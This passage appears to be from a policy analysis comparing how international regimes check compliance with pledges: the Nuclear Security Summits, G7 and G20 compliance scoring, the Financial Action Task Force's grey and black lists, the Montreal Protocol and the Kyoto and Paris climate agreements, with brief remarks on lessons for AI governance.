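Uranium removals are better evidence because much of the material went to the United States or Russia, so a second government took delivery. The White House counted more than 50 facilities in 30 countries where material was removed or diluted to a safer grade, with enough material in total for over 150 nuclear weapons. The UK government put the total at almost 3,000 kg from 27 countries, and Tobey put it at more than three tonnes. The largest project was in Japan, which sent away over 500 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium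 from one research facility in 2016.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 11 countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between the first summit and the end of April 2016 (other tallies give 13 or 14). Ukraine and Mexico finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina finished in April 2016, the month the last summit ended. If the dates were unrelated to the summits, an average of fewer than one of the 11 would fall in a summit month. Some governments may only have timed their announcements to the summits, but Ukraine's removal was valuable whenever it happened, because the country had held enough uranium for four bombs and Russia seized Crimea two years later.

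But four of the 11 countries (Austria, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit. The United States had been paying for removals long before 2010, and by the end of 2008 its programmes had brought nearly two tonnes of material into secure storage. Former senator Sam Nunn, quoted by ExchangeMonitor, said 52 countries had weapons-usable material in 1992. By January 2012, two months before the second summit, in Seoul, the number had fallen to 32, according to Security Today's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). About two-thirds of the fall to today's 22 therefore happened before that summit.

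Research reactor conversions slowed while the summits were running. Between 2009 and 2014, operators converted nine reactors from highly enriched uranium to a safer fuel, down from 18 in the previous five years. The drop does not show that governments were trying less, because more reactors closed in the later period and some of those still operating were technically difficult to convert. It also suggests that deadlines can do little to solve engineering problems.

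### The amended convention

The summits' main legal result was to bring a stalled treaty amendment into force. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally set security requirements only for civil material in international transport. In 2005 its members adopted an amendment that extended the requirements to material in storage and use, and to nuclear facilities. The amendment needed 101 ratifications to take effect but had only 34 by March 2010.

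Another 82 countries had ratified the amendment by mid-2018, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, and it took effect on 8 May 2016. Only 30 of the 82 were summit participants, but many more countries were outside the summits than in them. By 2018, 47 of the 53 participants had accepted the amendment, compared with about two-thirds of the convention's other members. Selection probably explains some of the difference, because countries with nuclear industries were more likely to be invited and also had more reason to care about the treaty. Still, the IAEA had been the amendment's official keeper throughout, and ratification sped up only after leaders took an interest.

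The amended convention obliges states to have rules for protecting nuclear material, but it does not specify what the rules should require or provide for verification. Members must tell the IAEA about the laws they pass to carry it out. Kees Nederlof, who prepared the last summit for the Netherlands, wrote in 2018 that only a small portion of members had complied with this duty under the original convention, and that the IAEA was reluctant to give details.

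### What the leaders handed over

Russia, which holds more nuclear material than any other country, boycotted the last summit. Its foreign ministry said the agenda was exhausted and the organisers were interfering in the work of bodies such as the IAEA. By then Russia was also under American sanctions over Ukraine, and Tobey thinks Obama's poor relationship with Putin may have played a part. The process had depended on Obama's popularity from the start, which made it vulnerable when another leader disliked him.

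Friendlier governments were tired of the summits. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, had attended all four with four different Belgian leaders, and compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it."

The participants had agreed that the 2016 summit would be the last, and they tried to make sure the work would continue. They approved five action plans with 137 commitments on what they would do as members of existing organisations. Forty countries also set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group so that the sherpas could keep meeting.

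| Successor | Its main work on nuclear security |
|---|---|
| IAEA | Writes guidance, trains staff, sends advisers and holds ministerial conferences |
| United Nations | Helps states pass laws against nuclear terrorism and smuggling |
| Interpol | Shares police information on smuggling and trains investigators |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Runs exercises and workshops for its member states |
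| Global Partnership | Pays for security improvements and matches donors with projects |
| Nuclear Security Contact Group | Brings senior officials together at least once a year |

None of these successors can inspect a site uninvited. The IAEA's security work is separate from its safeguards and only advisory. If a government asks, the agency sends experts to review the country's guards, fences and regulations. It carried out 27 such reviews from 2010 to 2016, none of them in Africa. That was about four a year, and the reviews had averaged a little over three a year since they began in 1996.

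Donors also control most of the money for the IAEA's nuclear security work. Between 2011 and 2016, its regular budget rose from €4.1 million to €5.4 million, while voluntary contributions rose from €18 million to €47.5 million. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits pledges at the summits with increasing the security office's funding. But governments can stop voluntary contributions at any time, which makes them an unreliable way to pay for permanent work.

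The ministerial conferences were supposed to continue the summits' practice of collecting pledges. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* lists four, in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. For the December 2016 conference, eight months after the last summit, American diplomats tried to persuade ministers to bring new pledges, but largely failed. Laura Holgate, Obama's former sherpa, blamed old arguments about funding, disarmament and military material. She noted that the countries having these arguments were mostly those that had been active at the summits, so the IAEA's wider membership was not the main problem. She also accused Russia of trying to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

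Holgate concluded in 2018 that momentum had slowed and that "Working-level officials often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made." Her admission is more credible because she had run the process and had good reason to defend it. By then the successor organisations had been active, including through more than ten exercises and workshops by the Global Initiative, but it is hard to know whether any of this made uranium harder to steal.

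### Scores since 2016

The best outside evidence on the years since comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that has scored countries' nuclear security since 2012. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* reported that seven countries had removed all or nearly all of their weapons-usable material in the two years before the 2014 edition. Only Uzbekistan did so before the next edition, according to NTI's *As Final Head of State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches*, so progress had slowed before the last summit. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of such material had fallen to 22 by 2020, when NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* came out, and it has not changed since.

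NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) then recorded the first decline in scores among countries with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities. According to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*, the median score of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, and 11 of them did less than before to reassure others through measures such as hosting peer reviews. Eight countries had enlarged their stocks, including Britain, France, India and Russia. But civilian use of highly enriched uranium was still declining, and in 2022 more than 100 countries attended the first review of the amended convention and agreed on how to proceed.

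NTI published the latest edition of its index on 15 September 2026 (NTI 2026). According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the score of the United States, which started the summits, fell from 76 to 66 out of 100, the largest drop for any country since the index began. NTI mainly blamed the Trump administration's orders weakening the independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had also lost about a tenth of its staff. Russia, which boycotted the last summit, fell by seven points to 47.

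Some countries have improved their nuclear security since the summits ended. The United Arab Emirates raised its score for security and control measures from 66 to 86 between 2023 and 2026, after tightening its rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting, according to Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking*.

The index is an imperfect measure of the summits' lasting effects. NTI works from public information, so it assesses laws, treaties and regulations more reliably than guards. It also counts political stability and armed conflict, which can lower a country's score even when nothing has changed at its nuclear sites. In 2023 these risks had worsened in 12 of the 22 countries with material. NTI also revises its criteria for each edition, though it recalculates the old scores to match. NTI advocates for nuclear security, and its staff have included Holgate, so it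 is not a neutral observer of the decline in nuclear security. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, its vice president, Roecker (2025), wrote that attention to the subject was at its lowest in decades.

### Deadlines or a mandate to check

The summits got governments to do things that no standing body had got them to do. The amendment is the best example, and the dates of the uranium removals are further evidence. But leaders' attention did not reliably improve security at the sites themselves. Belgium took part in every summit, yet it moved to put armed guards at its nuclear facilities only after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. In the United States, during the years of the summits, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through several barriers around the country's main store of highly enriched uranium.

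The rival explanation for the later decline is that nobody had a mandate to check whether states kept their pledges. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* describes discussions in which officials and experts from 29 countries agreed that the existing patchwork of voluntary arrangements and institutions was inadequate. A body with its own staff could at least have kept a list of unfinished pledges and continued to ask about them. The summits had provided both the chance that others would notice a broken pledge (p in the inequality) and the embarrassment that followed (L), and both shrank once there was no next meeting.

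An inspectorate would not have prevented the whole slowdown, however. Progress was already slowing by 2016, partly because the governments that found it easiest to give up their uranium had done so. Much of the remaining material belongs to nuclear-armed states, which would not have given it up at an inspector's request. Weeks before the last summit, Obama proposed cutting American spending on nuclear security cooperation by 24%. His officials said many projects were finished and work in Russia had ended, but they had earlier planned to spend almost twice as much. Inspectors could have reported the recent weakening of the American regulator but not reversed it.

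The summits' most lasting results came from work that governments had to do only once. A country that has shipped out its uranium does not need to renew the promise every year, and a ratified treaty stays ratified unless the country withdraws. Guarding a site takes continuing work, because staff leave, threats change and budgets come up for renewal each year. In the three years to 2023, countries with nuclear material or facilities made almost no progress on security culture or on protection against their own employees. Leaders could promise better guards and background checks at a summit, but somebody has to keep asking whether those promises are being kept, and since 2016 nobody has had the right to require an answer.

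## G7 and G20 pledges, and the Financial Action Task Force

The Nuclear Security Summits ended after six years, and officials soon began to forget the pledges, but the G7 and the G20 have kept meeting. The leaders of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada have held G7 summits since the 1970s, and the European Union also takes part. The G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, has met at leaders' level since 2008. A leader who makes a promise at either summit usually has to face the others again about a year later. Neither group has a permanent secretariat or inspectors, so much of the evidence on whether members keep their promises comes from researchers at the University of Toronto.

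### Scoring a summit

The university's G7 Research Group has published compliance reports since 1996, and a sister group covers the G20. After each summit, the researchers list every commitment in the leaders' statements. They choose a small sample that reflects the agenda and that members could act on within a year, then search public sources for what each member did. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the pledge. If S is the average score, the percentage is

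P = (S + 1) ÷ 2

An average of +0.5 therefore becomes 75%. If every member starts work on a pledge but none finishes, the result is 50%, so these percentages can overstate compliance.

The table gives results for two recent summits from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). The long-run averages come from *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, and *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026).

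| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges made | 148 | 174 |
| Pledges assessed | 20 | 13 |
| Average compliance | 80% | 70% |
| Best-kept pledge | 100% (four tied) | 93% |
| Worst-kept pledge | 31% | 48% |
| Long-run average | 78% | 71% |

Kananaskis was a poor result by recent standards, since the G7 scored 96% for its 2023 summit and 92% for 2024.

A high average score can hide a failure by the member whose compliance matters most. At Kananaskis, the leaders said they would explore all options to maximise pressure on Russia. Six of the eight members scored +1 on this pledge, Japan scored 0 and the United States scored −1. The average is 5 ÷ 8, or about +0.63, which converts to 81%. The method counts every member equally, although the United States can affect Russia's finances far more than Italy can.

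Vague pledges are also easier to keep. All eight members got full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology, supporting biodiversity, and continuing to work with poorer countries on infrastructure. Any G7 government would probably do something on each of these within a year, so the scores fit Downs and colleagues' argument that high compliance can reflect undemanding commitments. The lowest score was for one of the few pledges with a definite product, a roadmap with minimum standards for the trade in critical minerals.

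The scores cannot show that a summit caused anything, because analysts count whatever a government did on the subject, including what it had already planned. They also stop counting after about a year, so they rarely learn whether a promise lasted.

The Rio results happen to show how pledges fared after a change of leader. President Joe Biden agreed to the Rio pledges in November 2024, two months before Donald Trump replaced him. The United States then scored 27%, the lowest of the 21 members, with −1 on eight of the 13 pledges. It scored 73% on the Kananaskis pledges, which Trump himself had agreed to. Germany also changed its leader and the leading party in its government during the Rio period, but it scored 77%. New leaders do not necessarily drop their predecessors' promises, but the G20 has no way to make them keep promises they disagree with.

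Kirton, who directs the G20 group, compared 447 assessments made since 2008. Average compliance ranged from 81% on macroeconomic policy to 60% on crime and corruption, leaving aside regional security, which had only one assessment. On several subjects, members complied more when their ministers also met, or when the pledge had a short deadline or referred to the relevant international organisation. They also tended to comply more where leaders had made more pledges. According to *G7 France*, G7 leaders made an average of 22 trade pledges at the six summits with the best compliance on trade, more than double the usual ten. But leaders probably make more pledges on subjects they already care about, so extra pledges may not improve compliance.

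Kirton found that compliance averaged 74% on six subjects that each have a matching standing international organisation, such as the IMF for macroeconomic policy, against 71% on all subjects. That three-point difference is very small. Two of the six, trade and development, were below the overall average, and finance ministries would attend to macroeconomic policy without a summit.

The G20 has done little to check its own work. The G20 Research Group notes that very few of the pledges from the 2025 summit oblige members to monitor or report on what they do. At the leaders' request, South Africa's G20 presidency reviewed the G20's first full cycle of presidencies in the *G20@20 Review Report* (2025). According to Kirton's summary, the report acknowledged that the G20 had become less effective but recommended keeping it informal.

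### The promise to phase out fossil-fuel subsidies

Some pledges take much longer than a year to carry out. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil-fuel subsidies "over the medium term." They did not define "inefficient" or set a date. Each government decided which of its own subsidies qualified, and several, including Britain, Japan and Saudi Arabia, reported that they had none.

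Members later added voluntary peer reviews. Each government under review wrote a report on its own subsidies, and officials from other members and from the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, commented on it. China and the United States went first, in 2016, with China listing nine subsidies and the United States 16. Germany, Mexico, Indonesia and Italy followed by 2019, making six reviews in the pledge's first ten years. The reviews made some subsidies public, but governments could decline to take part and faced no penalty for keeping subsidies that the reviewers had criticised.

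The International Energy Agency estimates how much governments worldwide subsidise fuel by holding its price below market levels. Its total was about $300 billion for 2009, less than $200 billion for 2020 and more than $1 trillion for 2022. The swings mostly follow oil and gas prices, because a fixed price at the pump costs a government more when the world price rises. They are therefore little guide to policy, though they would have been much smaller if subsidies had been successfully phased out. India freed diesel prices in 2014 and Indonesia ended most petrol subsidies soon afterwards, but both had strained budgets and acted while oil was getting cheaper, so the G20 deserves at most part of the credit.

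In 2023, G20 leaders promised to increase their efforts to carry out the Pittsburgh pledge. The pledge had been in their declarations for 14 years, but most of the work was still to be done.

### A task force with a one-year mandate

The G7 had more success against money laundering. In July 1989 its leaders, worried about drug money, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) with a one-year mandate. FATF issued 40 recommendations in 1990. Its members kept renewing the mandate and added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. In 2019 they made the mandate open-ended, long after all seven leaders who created the group had left office.

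FATF is now a small standing body, with 65 staff in Paris according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022). FATF has about 40 members, and no treaty obliges them to follow its recommendations. Nine regional bodies extend the same standards to more than 200 economies, most of which had no part in writing them.

Under the recommendations, governments must criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing. They must also require banks to verify their customers' identities and check high-risk customers more closely, and set up a unit to receive reports of suspicious transactions.

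FATF members check one another through mutual evaluations, a demanding form of peer review. According to U4's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2015), each evaluation takes about a year and includes a visit by assessors from several other members, led by someone from the secretariat. The assessors grade the country's laws on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant and judge how well its system works in 11 areas. FATF publishes the report after its members have discussed it.

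A country with poor results has to show that it is fixing the problems. If it has too many failing grades, it can be publicly listed, but it first gets time to improve. The grey list is for countries that have promised to correct their faults under closer monitoring. In September 2022 it had 23 countries, including Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list almost permanently.

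### What listing did to national laws

The political scientist Julia Morse produced the main evidence that the lists work. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that banks moved money away from listed countries and that this led many more states to criminalise terrorist financing. She later developed the argument in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

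In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime. Governments passed many laws after the September attacks, but most had large gaps. Only about 20 countries had strong laws by 2009, but more than 100 did by 2015. FATF had standards on terrorist financing and was evaluating countries throughout, so standards and peer review probably cannot explain the increase on their own. FATF began publishing the lists in their present form in February 2010.

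In a talk on the book, Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws. After 60 months almost all of the listed countries had one, against only about 25% of the unlisted ones. She also describes listed countries as eight times more likely to adopt such a law. The figures are roughly consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption. At the slower rate, 75% of countries still have no strong law after 60 months. At eight times that rate, the share without one would be

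0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

so about 90% would have adopted it.

The usual selection effect is reversed here, because FATF lists the countries with the worst systems. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the others. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Listed countries also received a specific set of reforms to complete and closer attention from FATF, which may account for part of the effect. Even so, the gap is very large, and the comparison group makes this better evidence of changed behaviour than the arms-control cases.

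### Banks as enforcers

FATF has no power to fine a country or cut it off from the financial system. In Morse's account, banks and investors impose the penalty. Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers, and these fines came to close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore need a way to judge which countries are risky, and a public list is easy to add to their calculations. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there.

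Local banks then lobby their own government for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending hardly changed when FATF first put the country on its grey list, but it dropped sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Companies that handle the money that Filipinos abroad send home became important supporters of new laws.

FATF's evaluations raise the chance that others notice a breach (p in the deterrence inequality), and the banks add to the loss that follows (L). No government can veto the banks' decisions the way Russia vetoed Security Council measures against Syria. Zerden points out that a listed country also cannot persuade FATF to stop the banks, because FATF never told the banks to act against most listed countries.

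Researchers disagree about whether this penalty is real. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) used fuller data on which countries FATF had listed and found that the apparent effect on bank lending disappeared. Banks use many other lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients, so a listing may add little to what they know.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) did find that grey-listing reduced inflows, by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that would be $325–650 million a quarter. They estimated how far money flows departed from their expected path around a grey-listing, and separately looked for a sudden change on the date FATF published it. They argue that earlier studies often missed the effect because annual data blur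 the date of listing and because banks start to react during the evaluation.

Listing probably has some economic cost, though estimates of its size depend on the data and method. Morse's main result does not depend heavily on that size, because a government that passes a law for fear that banks will leave has still passed the law. The size may matter more for whether the effect lasts. If banks do not leave, governments could eventually notice and stop worrying about the list.

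### Laws on paper

States find it much easier to outlaw money laundering than to stop it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendation to make laundering a crime. Yet a leak from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Field experiments have also found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, with wealthy countries among the worst offenders.

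Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder, so it is very hard to tell whether FATF has reduced it. Morse does not try to measure this in her book, but she finds that terrorist attacks are fewer and less deadly after countries adopt strong laws. She acknowledges that governments worried enough to pass these laws may also be taking other measures. FATF has at least recognised the problem, and its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, puts more weight on whether a country's system works in practice.

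### Burdens on poorer countries, and politics

Much of the harm falls on poorer countries, and the people affected include some of the world's poorest. Lagarda and Verastegui found the fall in inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a while no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Anti-laundering rules are only one reason for these withdrawals, along with other banking regulation.

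FATF has urged banks to assess individual clients instead of abandoning whole countries, but it cannot force them to do so, or to return once a country has carried out its reforms. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the grey list.

Critics also see the lists as a way for rich countries to impose their priorities on others. A small state with little financial crime has to pass the same laws as a large financial centre. Powerful members do not fully control who gets listed, though. Morse counted at least 18 official American allies on the grey list, and Turkey, a member of both FATF and NATO, changed its laws after FATF threatened to suspend it. But FATF has never grey-listed the United States, even though leaks have shown people hiding money in American trusts.

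After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FATF's members excluded it from leadership and advisory roles, and in February 2023 they suspended its membership. These measures were openly political, a response to the war rather than to Russia's banking rules. Ukraine also asked the members to blacklist Russia that year, but they did not. Russia still had to meet FATF's standards but could no longer help write them. The suspension may well have been justified, but it makes FATF's claim to be a technical body harder to defend.

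### From a summit to a permanent reviewer

FATF gave a summit's decision a permanent reviewer that can embarrass a government without its consent, which the Nuclear Security Summits and the G20's subsidy pledge never had. The comparison with subsidies is not entirely fair, though, because the gain (g) from breaking the subsidy pledge was much larger. A government can easily pass a law against terrorist financing, while higher fuel prices can bring protesters onto the streets. A reviewer with a public list might have made more governments admit to their subsidies, but getting them to end those subsidies would have been harder.

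FATF also became effective slowly. Its early members rejected blacklists and relied on evaluation and peer pressure. They published their first list in 2000, abandoned that approach a few years later, and started the present system in 2010. It took them about 20 years to find a form of pressure that changed laws in most of the countries they listed. Governments did create FATF itself quickly, and a former G20 sherpa, writing in IPS Journal in 2026, cites this as proof that they can set up a new body quickly and wants them to do the same for AI.

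## Ozone and climate, two environmental regimes with different follow-up

The Financial Action Task Force got countries to change their laws partly because banks made business more expensive for those with bad reports. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer uses trade to put pressure on countries too, but its richer members also pay the poorer ones to comply. In climate policy, governments first tried binding targets with penalties in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, then switched in the 2015 Paris Agreement to targets that each country sets for itself.

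### How the ozone treaty works

The Montreal Protocol gives each member a timetable for phasing out the production and consumption of listed chemicals. Every year each government reports its figures to a secretariat in Nairobi, which works out consumption from them:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 1,000 tonnes, imports 200 and exports 500 is counted as having consumed 700. The secretariat compares that figure with the country's limit for the year. It has no inspectors to check the factories, so the figure's accuracy depends on what the government knows and chooses to report.

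If a country's figures are late or too high, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, ten member countries elected by the others. A member can also report itself or raise concerns about another member. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a country that raises concerns about another must supply supporting information, which the secretariat must send to the accused country within two weeks. The committee makes recommendations, and the annual meeting of all the parties decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals with other members.

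Governments set the committee up as a temporary body and later made it permanent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance Procedure*. Most of its work is routine. Armenia, for example, recently asked to revise the 2020 to 2022 figures that determine its future limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. Higher figures would let it use more of them for years. The committee found the supporting information insufficient and held the request back.

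In 1995, Russia and several other countries from the former Soviet bloc warned that they would miss the 1996 deadline for giving up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The treaty's parties supported foreign funding for Russia's phase-out, but they tied it to regular reporting and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected, but it closed its last CFC plants at the end of 2000 with money from abroad. Victor, in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, judged that in its first six years the committee had already contributed significantly to the treaty's effectiveness.

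Developing countries got an extra ten years to meet the main deadlines. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund to pay these countries' additional costs of converting or closing factories. Donors agreed to provide $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Fund pays for large projects in instalments, so a country that falls behind can lose the next payment.

Members may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and trade limits also cover some products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive, and by 2009 every country in the UN had ratified the treaty.

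The parties can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list, without a new round of ratification. They have done so at seven of their annual meetings. Adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment.

Members have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

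### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam. By 2010 its production was banned worldwide except for minor uses, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, but those emissions should have declined slowly.

Scientists can check this without asking any government. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about one fifty-second of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so

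emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and lost about 104,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, then 54,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air. If it falls by only 37,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 67,000 tonnes. The real calculation also allows for changes in the winds that carry the gas upwards. In May 2018 a team led by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

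Journalists and an environmental group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, soon found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded growing spikes when polluted air blew past, and the team used weather models to work out where that air came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The team could not locate the source of the rest, partly because large parts of the world have no station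 close enough.

The treaty's reporting system had missed all of this. The producers were also breaking Chinese law, so their output did not appear in the figures China reported under the treaty. No evidence has emerged that the central government approved of the producers, and it may well not have known how many there were.

The treaty's standing bodies became useful once the scientists had published. In November 2018 the parties asked its scientific and technical panels to investigate, and the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund questioned China about its monitoring. The Fund had a direct interest because it had agreed to pay China $150 million to stop making CFCs. China inspected foam factories and closed some illegal plants, although its environment ministry was still questioning the research in June 2019, as Caixin's *In Depth* (2019) reported. By 2019 global emissions had fallen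 by about a quarter, to near their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had also dropped.

The parties never formally found China in breach. Publicity, Chinese policing and pressure from other members all came within about a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The treaty gave governments a scheduled meeting where they could raise the matter and experts who could follow it up. But the breach had gone on for about five years before anyone outside China reported it, and its discovery depended on stations that scientists ran for research.

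### Why ozone was easier

CFCs nearly disappeared for reasons other than the Implementation Committee's work. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost and expected to sell them. The United States had also banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

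The American government's estimates also favoured action. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency put the long-run cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefits, mostly avoided skin cancers, at more than $3 trillion. It expected benefits of more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part. For the United States, then, the gain from cheating (g in the deterrence inequality) was negative. Poorer countries faced a net cost, and for them the Fund probably mattered more than any committee.

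Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and steelworks in every country. Replacing these sources is far more expensive than changing the gas in a refrigerator, and a country that acts alone gets only a small share of the benefit.

### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which could impose penalties. A country that exceeded its limit would lose the right to sell emission permits and had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. For example, a country that emitted 120 units against a limit of 100 would lose 20 × 1.3 = 26 units from its next allowance.

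The enforcement branch suspended several countries, including Greece, Bulgaria and Ukraine, from trading permits because of faults in how they counted their emissions, and restored their rights once they had corrected the problem. This was a real success, but it was limited to emissions accounting.

The penalty for excess emissions was weak because each country had to agree to its own next allowance. A country that expected to lose 26 units could hold out for a looser limit or refuse to accept one at all. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above it. In December 2011 its environment minister said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice that month that it would withdraw, and it was out a year later, two weeks before the period ended.

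The deterrence inequality needs a correction for treaties that members can leave. If X is the cost of leaving, a government that is caught will pay X instead of the penalty (L) whenever X is smaller. Cheating therefore pays unless

p × min(L, X) > g

Kyoto's penalties applied to countries that missed their targets, not to countries that left the treaty. The United States had never ratified it and lost no trade by staying out, so Canada had little reason to expect to lose trade by leaving. A country that left the Montreal Protocol, however, would lose access to ozone-depleting chemicals and to export markets for products that contained them. These trade limits may therefore have done more than the compliance procedure to make the protocol last.

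All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol to the end of its first commitment period met their emissions limits, some by buying permits from others. This is a weak test of enforcement, because the country most clearly heading for failure had withdrawn, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry had left Russia and Ukraine with more permits than they needed.

### What Paris asks for

The Paris Agreement requires every member to set its own emissions target every five years and to make each one more ambitious than the last. Members are not obliged to reach their targets, but they must report on their emissions and progress every two years under common rules. Outside experts review the reports for accuracy and completeness, but the rules forbid them from judging whether a target is adequate. A 12-member compliance committee can ask a government why it has failed to submit a target or a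 report, but cannot impose penalties.

Countries review the adequacy of the targets only collectively, in a "global stocktake" every five years. The next is due in 2028, although National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes that the latest assessment from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may not be ready in time. The IPCC is the model for several proposed scientific panels on AI.

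Even the duty to submit something on time has been hard to enforce. New targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, and only 13 countries met the deadline. By the end of September, 60 had submitted or announced one, Health Policy Watch reported. The number had reached 163 by 9 November 2026, with about 30 still missing, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for this year's climate conference. The first two-yearly reports were due at the end of 2024. By late October 2026, two months before the second were due, 137 had been received, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). Not all the countries that haven't reported are in breach, because the poorest countries and small islands may report at their discretion. The countries that have reported produce about 85% of global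 emissions.

### The gap between pledges and goals

The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C and could at best return to it by 2100. The figures come from UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

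| | Emissions in 2035, compared with 2025 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Countries carry out their pledges in full | 11–15% lower | 2.6°C by 2100 |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 24% lower | Peak of 1.9°C |
| Lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C | 45% lower | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C |

UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, gives 2.7°C and finds that action has essentially stalled for five years.

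Defenders of the agreement can point to a better trend over a longer period. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Governments drafting this year's conference text credited Paris with bringing expected warming down from over 4°C, on some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans. The slowdown is real, but solar and wind power also grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. Policy helped make them cheap, and some of that policy predated the agreement. I don't know how much of the slowdown to credit to the agreement, and it seems that no one else does either.

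### American withdrawals and the Antalya conference

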